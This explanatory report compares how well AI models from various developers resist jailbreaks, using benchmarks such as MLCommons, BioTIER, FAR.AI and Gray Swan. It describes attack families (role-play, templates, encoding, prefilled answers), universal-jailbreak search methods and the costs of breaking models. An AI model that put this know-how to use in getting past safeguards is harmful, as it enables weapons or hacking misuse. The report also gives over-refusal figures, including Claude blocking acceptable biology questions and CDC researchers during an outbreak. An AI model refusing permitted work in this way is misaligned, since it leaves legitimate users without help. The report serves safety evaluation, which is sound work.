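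Attacking the bare model misses system-level safeguards. Conley and Chang deliberately tested this way and warn that their results don't describe finished products. This method favours some developers over others. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Grok 4.6's refusals of dangerous biology tasks came mostly from the model itself, while the other models it compared relied overwhelmingly on moderation around them. Removing that moderation would lower the other models' scores far more than Grok's.

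Reasoning settings can have as large an effect as the choice of model. Many models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers can often turn this reasoning off to save time and money. When Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast both ways, the success rate of attacks in conversations was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. A company that switched reasoning off could lose most of that protection without knowing it, and a test of "Grok 4.1 Fast" that doesn't state the setting is of little use.

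### Who decides what counts as a success

Testers have to decide whether each answer shows that the attack succeeded. Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually use another model, called the judge, to make this decision.

Biroli had two widely used judges score the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. IBM's Granite Guardian gave an attack success rate of 4.4%, almost 15 times the 0.3% given by the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. Over 50 independent attempts, the higher rate would mean an 89% chance of at least one success and the lower rate a 14% chance.

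Granite raised more false alarms, while HarmBench missed more harmful answers. Biroli checked 500 answers from a separate run by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite had flagged were truly harmful, compared with 79% of those that HarmBench had flagged. But Granite had caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, compared with 30% for HarmBench.

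Both judges may also have missed most of the harmful answers. Three of the 96 clearly labelled answers that both had passed were harmful. The judges passed about 3.8 million answers between them, so if even 1% of those were harmful, they missed about 38,000, more than the roughly 29,000 they caught together. The sample is too small to give the true rate, and the hand labels reflect Biroli's own idea of harm.

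Judge errors are especially misleading in repeated attacks, because a single false alarm makes it look as if the attack succeeded. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. In Biroli's hardest requests, some answers were flagged only by Granite. Of the 97 such answers that were labelled, 2 were harmful, so most of these apparent successes were mistakes.

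Testers also disagree about what a judge should look for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, note that a study may count an attack as successful when the model doesn't refuse, when it makes a real effort to answer, or only when it gives the attacker what they wanted. They sometimes couldn't reproduce other teams' published success rates, partly because definitions differed and partly because newer models had better defences.

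### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues built their benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, and released the results in October 2026. They tested each model twice, first with plain harmful requests and then with the same requests inside known jailbreaks, so that the difference would show the effect of the attack.

They tried about 12,000 existing test prompts on 12 models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. The remaining requests could cause harm but were usually refused, so the jailbreaks had refusals to overcome. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 types of harm, 264 in all.

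The team applied 12 published attack techniques and later dropped one because the judge couldn't score it reliably. Each attack was a single message. The team kept the exact attacks secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It tested eight open-weight models, three small enough for a class it called "accessible" and five larger.

A group of judge models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measured how far the answer treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measured how much practical help it gave. For most types of harm, an answer that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe, so an answer could fail for explaining how to commit a crime even if it condemned the crime.

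The benchmark's central measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across all the models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The effect varied considerably by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
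| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy violations | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps were largest for violent crimes and weapons, the topics that models had refused most reliably when asked plainly. Jailbreaks get around refusals, so they make the most difference where a model normally refuses. For sexual content, the models had already given many unsafe answers without an attack.

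Success rates also varied by type of attack. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a particular structure did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that disguised the text with codes or small changes mostly succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The overall rate of 18.65% averages strong and weak attacks, so it understates the danger from an attacker who knows which ones work.

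The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B had a positive gap of 3.3 points.

The gap measures how much an attack changes a model's behaviour, so a model that was already unsafe can still score well, with a small or negative gap. Suppose Alder's chatbot gives unsafe answers to 30% of plain requests and 31% of disguised ones, while Birch's gives them to 1% and 9%. Alder's gap is one point and Birch's is eight, but Birch's chatbot is much safer on both kinds of request.

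Maple and colleagues offer other explanations for the negative gaps, but their results don't show which of them apply. A model may give a harmless answer because it didn't understand a disguised request, in which case a more capable successor could be easier to jailbreak. The judge may miss harm in an answer that is itself in code. A model may also have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. This would be a real defence, but it might fail against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

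The judge adds further uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have rated at least 37.9% of any model's answers unsafe, and it rated less than half that share unsafe under attack. The human-labelled set probably contained more difficult cases than the benchmark did. Most of the 859 labelled answers had only one human reviewer, which also limits how well the judge's accuracy can be measured.

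Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise, and prefer to grade each model relative to a fixed reference model. That removes errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that affect some models or attacks more than others. Part of the 7.57-point gap may exist because answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. Comparing it with the 19.8-point gap in an earlier release of the benchmark doesn't help, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge were all different.

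### Refusing too much

Maple and colleagues point out that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A chatbot that refused every request would come first in any ranking based on attack success rates alone. Testers can guard against this by also measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models refuse inappropriate biology requests and still answer acceptable ones. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them, which seek information that a general user shouldn't get, such as how to evade the screening of DNA orders. It should answer the other 144, many of which are deliberately close to the boundary. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times and had three judge models vote on the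 answers.

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of the dangerous prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would therefore rank first on these refusals alone, but it also answered the smallest share of the acceptable questions, 76.3%. Most models answered more than 98% of them.

Its mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary, so they don't mean that it refused a quarter of ordinary biology questions. Such mistakes can still matter. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

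A harmonic mean can reward both kinds of good behaviour in a single score. If a model refuses a share a of dangerous requests and correctly answers a share b of harmless ones, its score is 2ab/(a + b). A model that refuses everything has b = 0 and scores zero. On the BioTIER figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 85%. xAI promotes Grok 4.6 with a score of this kind from LatchBio's tests, where it refused 59.2% of dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones. The formula gives equal weight to wrongly blocking a scientist and wrongly helping an attacker, which few people would accept for biological weapons. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers apply their own weights.

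SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off between answering dangerous prompts and refusing acceptable ones "real but bounded". In May 2026, for example, Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the dangerous prompts and still answered more than 95% of the acceptable ones. A high average refusal score can also hide a serious gap. The four Claude models with the highest refusal scores still answered up to 83% of the prompts on one undisclosed dangerous topic, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

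BioTIER doesn't measure jailbreak resistance directly, because its prompts contain no attacks. A model could refuse nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. BioTIER also doesn't check whether the answers are accurate enough to help anyone. It is useful here because it shows how many of a model's refusals block legitimate users.

### Scores after release

A model's name can stay the same while its safeguards change. Marshall and colleagues discovered this when they tested four models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first round, with the same prompts and the same method of judging:

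| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini rose from last of the four models to second. In May, all its refusals came from the model itself, but in July almost all came from blocks in Google's service, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier. The share of acceptable questions that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Google had apparently made Gemini stricter without blocking many more legitimate requests.

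SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two large changes between early October and early November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the acceptable questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic said that month that it had been reducing false alarms from its classifiers. Grok 4.7 refused fewer dangerous prompts, down from 88.5% to about 80%, and answered slightly more of the acceptable questions.

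SecureBio traced both changes to blocks in the companies' services, not to the models. Most other models stayed steady, so old results still have some value, but a system card describes a product only as it was around its launch. Anyone comparing developers should use tests from the same few days, or at least check that the safeguards didn't change between tests.

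## Whose models resist jailbreaks best when tested side by side?

In an early attempt at a direct comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. The tests were run with some outer safeguards relaxed, so they mainly measured what the companies had trained into the models.

OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. On jailbreaks, both Claude models did worse than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the comparison, and the smaller o4-mini. The Claude models did best when a user's instructions conflicted with the standing instructions of the business that built the chatbot. They followed the rule that the business's instructions come first, known as the instruction hierarchy, slightly better than o3 did.

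Anthropic's tests covered other behaviour, including flattery and willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with harmful requests in simulated settings more readily than o3 or the Claude models did, so OpenAI's models differed a good deal. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models far better and had only limited access to the other's. All these models are several generations old, but the exercise is early evidence that a developer can lead on one kind of resistance and trail on another.

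### FAR.AI's test of four developers

FAR.AI ran a much larger comparison in the summer of 2026. Timm and colleagues used the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They reached each model through its developer's paid interface, so they attacked both the model and any classifiers the developer ran there.

They began with 67 simple techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. They adapted the techniques because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document. The rest strengthen the request, disguise it, or press for more detail after the first answer. Together they allow more than 100 million combinations, so the team tested two samples:

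- 1,000 random combinations, spread evenly over the 23 main techniques.
- 500 combinations chosen by one experienced attacker, who left out techniques that seldom work but still had to cover all 23 evenly.

The team tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. Half are requests for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and outside specialists reviewed this half. The rest are less technical but have a plainly harmful aim in their wording. The team drafted many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because closed models often refused.

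Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million attempts for four models, so the team eliminated weak attacks in stages. It judged each attack separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack faced eight requests and went forward if it worked on at least four.
2. It then faced 24 new requests and again had to work on at least half.
3. Finally, it faced all 72 requests in the domain. If it worked on at least 75% of them, it counted as a universal jailbreak.

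This procedure should lose few good attacks at the first stage. If an attack has a 75% chance of working on any given request, independently of the others, it will work on at least four out of eight requests about 97% of the time.

| Model | Tested in the week of | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
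|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July 2026 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June 2026 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were far more often universal than those found by random search. Some 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. They also tended to work in more domains at once. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had exposed. Across the ten model-domain pairs (two models and five domains), success rates for the two sets of attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could therefore find most of its weak areas with an automated search, without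 an expert.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks, so luck with a single release doesn't explain the two companies' results.

Grok shows that a developer's progress can be uneven. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, which the team tested in the week of 29 June, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more in total against the newer model.

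FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro either. In the same week, on 2 July, SecureBio repeated an earlier test and found that Google's service was blocking many dangerous biology requests that the model used to answer. This blocking may explain FAR.AI's result, but neither test confirms that it does.

### The cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money the team spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower figure, $24, for hacking with Grok 4.5, apparently calculated the same way but for that domain alone.

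An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated how much someone would spend before finding the first:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts needed to test each attack

The imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicate attacks. Ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks, because an attacker who misses one version will probably miss the others.

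| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |

The amounts depend heavily on the attacker's method. Someone who skipped the screening and tested every attack in full would need $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, outside biology, and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers varied. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the amounts are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real criminal would pay.

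The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, and it is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology. It reflects how thoroughly the team searched, so it can't be used to rank the models that reached it.

The bound follows from a standard rule that if none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. If the random attacks were a fair sample of the whole collection, a model could pass this test and still be vulnerable to a great many combinations, though they would be hard to find by random search.

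### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. It checked whether each answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful jailbreak.

Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand to test this judge. It agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of those that were. Agreement was 86% before reviewers rechecked the 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. They did not recheck the cases where judge and human had agreed, so the review could raise the agreement but not lower it.

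The missed jailbreaks can push an attack below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%. The problem is greatest in biology, where the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks in the sample. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%.

The real miss rate must vary between attacks, since the team recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. It may also be lower for the strongest attacks, because the sample from the two weaker models deliberately included equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in other areas.

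The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the gap between the companies. It missed jailbreaks at nearly the same rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The team also checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the final labels included no jailbreaks. The first reviewers had marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbroken, none of which the judge had flagged, but the second reviewers overruled them. Even if the first reviewers were right, five answers out of 100 would fall far short of a universal jailbreak.

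### What FAR.AI left out

The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues excluded because each one requires its own search against a live model. That would have been too expensive for so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stall. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore applies only to fixed attacks, which are easier to resist. The skilled attackers who worked with Davies could adapt their attacks, and they broke every system they tried, though those systems were older.

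All 360 requests were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often each model refuses legitimate requests. This matters especially for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers have also flagged some harmless requests.

The researchers also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it would without safeguards, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the effect disappears as models become more capable, and they doubt that it could explain such large differences. Applying the AI Security Institute's stricter standard, which requires answers to be roughly as accurate as an unprotected model's, would test this more directly.

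The team ran the two winners, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort in the first stage, and ran the other two models at high effort throughout. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so using the same setting for every model would probably not have changed the order.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told a reporter that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks vary in severity. His objection is partly fair, since the researchers did not measure how much an attacker would gain from each answer. But they chose requests about weapons and serious hacking, and counted an attack only if it succeeded on most of them. In its response, Anthropic credited sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond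 to the reporter.

### Newer and broader tests

Every model in FAR.AI's comparison now has a successor. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker's newest reports cover models released in November.

Its chemical and biological tests combine single messages with longer conversations, and each covers 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The scores are the chance that one attempt succeeds:

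| Model | Report dated | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's lead over Google has therefore held for a new generation of models and a different set of attacks. The lead is larger than the difference between OpenAI's own two models, though that difference is not trivial. If attempts are independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons needs about 30 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 50 against Astra.

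Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are facing, so a company's reputation cannot influence how hard they try. In the challenge held from 16 to 27 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 ranked models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Participants could adapt their attacks, so the competition is a useful complement to FAR.AI's fixed ones. However, its percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because participants chose their own methods and differed in skill.

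*Toward a safer future*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced a safety index that covers 56 models. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals survive common attacks. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment such as political bias.

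This combination makes the overall score a poor measure of jailbreak resistance. Two models could score the same if one resists attacks well but refuses too many harmless questions, while the other does the opposite. The company's adversarial test, viewed separately, is more useful for choosing a model for its resistance.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone planning serious harm could run an open-weight model the same way. But a gap between a closed model and an open one may then come entirely from the protections around the closed model.

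*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) extends the comparison to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, and to models that interpret or create images. It includes no Claude model, so it can't show whether Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks best.

FAR.AI has tested two other Chinese models separately. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. When they started its answers for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. Shallow safety alignment would produce this weakness.

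In May, FAR.AI had reported success rates of 98 to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain it tested. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative Resilience Gap in the MLCommons benchmark, which averages results over many techniques. A determined attacker needs only one technique that works, and a model can resist most techniques but fail almost every time against one.

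### Where the rankings agree

The next table shows how the main American developers compare in six tests. The orders include only models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Test | Date | Hardest to jailbreak first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the 2025 exchange | Published August 2025 | o3 and o4-mini; then Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Conley and Chang, attacks in conversations | Published 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5.4; Gemini 3 Pro |
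| HarmBench, from the HELM Safety suite | May 2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.7; Grok 4.3; Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Timm and colleagues, universal jailbreaks | June–July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (tied); Gemini 3.1 Pro; Grok 4.5 |
| 0DIN, known exploits | September 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Grok 4.20; GPT-5.4 |
| Gray Swan, chemical and biological misuse | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol; Gemini 4 Neon |

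OpenAI's models resisted jailbreaks better than Google's in four of the five tests that included both companies. Anthropic's models also did better than Google's in all three tests that included those two.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI's did better in two tests and Anthropic's in one, and FAR.AI's test with fixed attacks didn't show which were more resistant. Conley and Chang tested the models without system-level safeguards, so their result favours Anthropic's model-level training but doesn't cover the classifiers that both companies now rely on.

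Google and xAI also rank in a different order on different tests. Grok 4.3 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HarmBench, but Grok 4.5 was several times cheaper to break in FAR.AI's test. The different Grok versions may explain part of this. The type of test probably matters too, since HarmBench averages results over many requests, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that could be reused across a whole domain.

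The clearest exception to the general pattern is *LLM rankings*, a live table from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that Mozilla set up. 0DIN tests models against exploits that researchers have already confirmed. In September 2026, these exploits succeeded on 36% of attempts against GPT-5.4, 34% against Grok 4.20 and 18% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

This ranking deserves less weight for several reasons. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 each faced 1,385 attempts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash faced 1,683, so the attacks were not identical. The models were also not the companies' newest flagships. On the same page, 0DIN listed the five most jailbroken model families of the previous six months, with Grok first and GPT fifth, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4 having the worst score of any single model. Even so, 0DIN's figures are a reason not to assume that every OpenAI model is as well protected as the best one.

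### The testers' ties to developers

Most of these testers work with the companies they rank, or sell services in the same market. The 2025 exchange is the clearest example because OpenAI and Anthropic, which were direct competitors, tested each other's models. In OpenAI's tests, its own reasoning models did better on jailbreaks, but Claude did better on the instruction hierarchy, a result OpenAI would probably have left out if the exercise had been purely self-serving.

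FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it has worked with developers. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an account of its work, says that its attacks on GPT-5 and a separate test of persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI also showed the full leaderboard report to the leading companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Google got a bad result despite its connection with FAR.AI.

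Gray Swan has closer ties to the industry. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. Its tracker also credits Meta on a test of whether AI agents cheat, and includes results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company publishes an independence policy, but readers should keep the link to OpenAI in mind when OpenAI's models rank first. FAR.AI found a similar gap between OpenAI and Google using different attacks, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

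Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions and offers companies help with benchmarking. It developed the list of risks behind its safety index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, and with support from about two dozen other organisations. These include Gray Swan and Cisco, so the testers are not entirely independent of one another either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are not among the organisations listed.

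Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI and can gain customers when models look vulnerable. 0DIN promotes its ranking to corporate security teams. Ma and colleagues mostly list universities and a research institute as their employers, though several give no affiliation.

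## Do better-rated developers have more resistant models?

In 2026, better-rated developers tended to have models that were harder to jailbreak, but at most nine companies can be compared, and the pattern changes with the test. The link can be checked by combining figures published by the Future of Life Institute and by Timm and colleagues, though neither set out to study it.

### Four companies and a tie

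Timm and colleagues tested models from four companies that the institute also graded:

| Company | Index score | Rank | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | over $14,000 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | over $14,000 | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | $278 | 3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 4 | $58 | 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tie for the first two places on cost, so each gets the average rank of 1.5.

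Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation starts from how far each rank is from the average rank of 2.5. For the index, these distances are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For the costs, they are −1, −1, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the two distances for each company and adding the results gives 4.5. The squared distances add up to 5 for the index and 4.5 for the costs, so the correlation is

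4.5 / √(5 × 4.5) ≈ 0.95

The correlation of 0.95 is the highest possible with a tie at the top, but it is weak evidence because it covers only four companies. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those orders give 0.95 because swapping the tied companies changes nothing. Agreement this good would therefore happen 1 time in 12 even if ratings had no connection with resistance. A perfect match with no tie would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

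A different test of the same companies gives a weaker result. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark whose scores the index includes, OpenAI's model ranked first of the four in May 2026, followed by Anthropic's, xAI's and Google's. This ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the index, and 5 of the 24 possible rankings would match the index at least that closely.

The 0.95 is slightly more convincing because the reviewers' evidence can't have included FAR.AI's results. The institute gave them that evidence several weeks before FAR.AI began its tests.

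### Nine companies in the index

The index itself offers a comparison of all nine companies. Its Current Harms domain is a rough measure of how safely models behave, and the other five domains mostly cover practices. Converting the letter grades to points (2.7 for a B-, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F and so on) gives these figures:

| Company | Average of the other five domains | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
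| Anthropic | 2.52 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.12 | 0.7 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0 |

The rank correlation between practices and Current Harms is 0.73 for all nine companies. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. Without the top three companies, the correlation drops to 0.06. Using the points instead of the ranks gives almost the same results, 0.74 for all nine companies and 0.05 for the lower six.

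Most of the agreement therefore comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest averages for practices and the three highest grades for Current Harms. If the two lists were unrelated, the chance of the same three companies leading both would be 1 in 84, because there are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff at three was chosen after seeing the grades.

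The figure of 0.06 for the lower six is much less reliable, because the published letters are rounded down. Z.ai's six letters average 0.57, but its published overall score is 0.88. The overall scores restore some of the lost detail. xAI's score of 0.65 is an average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to 3.9. Its F in Current Harms could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7, so the other five domains add up to between 3.2 and 3.9, an average of 0.64 to 0.78.

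The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. These three companies are too close to rank on practices, so the correlation for the lower six could be from about zero to 0.6, depending on their true order. For all nine companies, it stays between about 0.7 and 0.9. The index is good evidence of a gap between the top three and the other six, but it can't show whether better practices go with better outcomes among those six.

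### Circularity and other limits

Comparing Current Harms with the overall scores would be circular, because the overall scores already include Current Harms. The correlation would be 0.88 for all nine companies and 0.60 for the lower six. On practices alone, xAI is roughly level with Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but its F in Current Harms brings its overall score below theirs. That grade would therefore lower xAI on both measures and make them seem to agree.

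Leaving Current Harms out of the average avoids comparing that grade partly with itself, but the same panel still graded all six domains. A reviewer who admired Anthropic's safety framework may have judged its incidents more favorably, which would create a correlation even if the framework had no effect on the models.

Current Harms also covers much more than jailbreaks, and Meta's D- is the clearest example. The institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark model on any of the four sets of safety benchmarks, so the grade can't reflect measured jailbreak resistance. One reviewer pointed instead to Meta's record on children's safety and a $375 million jury verdict against the company.

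Using test scores directly avoids both problems. The next table compares the five-domain averages with each measure of resistance:

| Measure of resistance | Companies | Rank correlation with practices | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | 4 | 0.95 | – |
| Current Harms grade | 9 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| HarmBench | 8 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Agent Red Teaming | 7 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

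HarmBench gives almost the same overall correlation as Current Harms, but here most of the agreement between ratings and scores comes from the bottom of the table, where DeepSeek and Mistral have both the lowest ratings and the lowest scores. The three top-rated developers are not clearly ahead of the rest, since Alibaba Cloud ties with OpenAI for first place and xAI's Grok 4.3 beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five best HarmBench scores are all between 0.87 and 0.99, so small differences can change the order near the top.

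Agent Red Teaming does show the gap, with the three best-rated companies getting the three best scores. The 0.74 for the remaining companies means very little, because only four are left and three of them score within one point of each other.

Developers' ratings are a fair guide to which companies did best and worst on these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did well on all of them, and Mistral and DeepSeek did badly wherever they were tested. Ratings are much less useful for the companies in between, because the order of Google, xAI and Alibaba Cloud changes from one test to the next.

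### Does something else explain both?

Even a strong correlation would not prove that good practices make models harder to jailbreak. Something else, such as money, could improve both.

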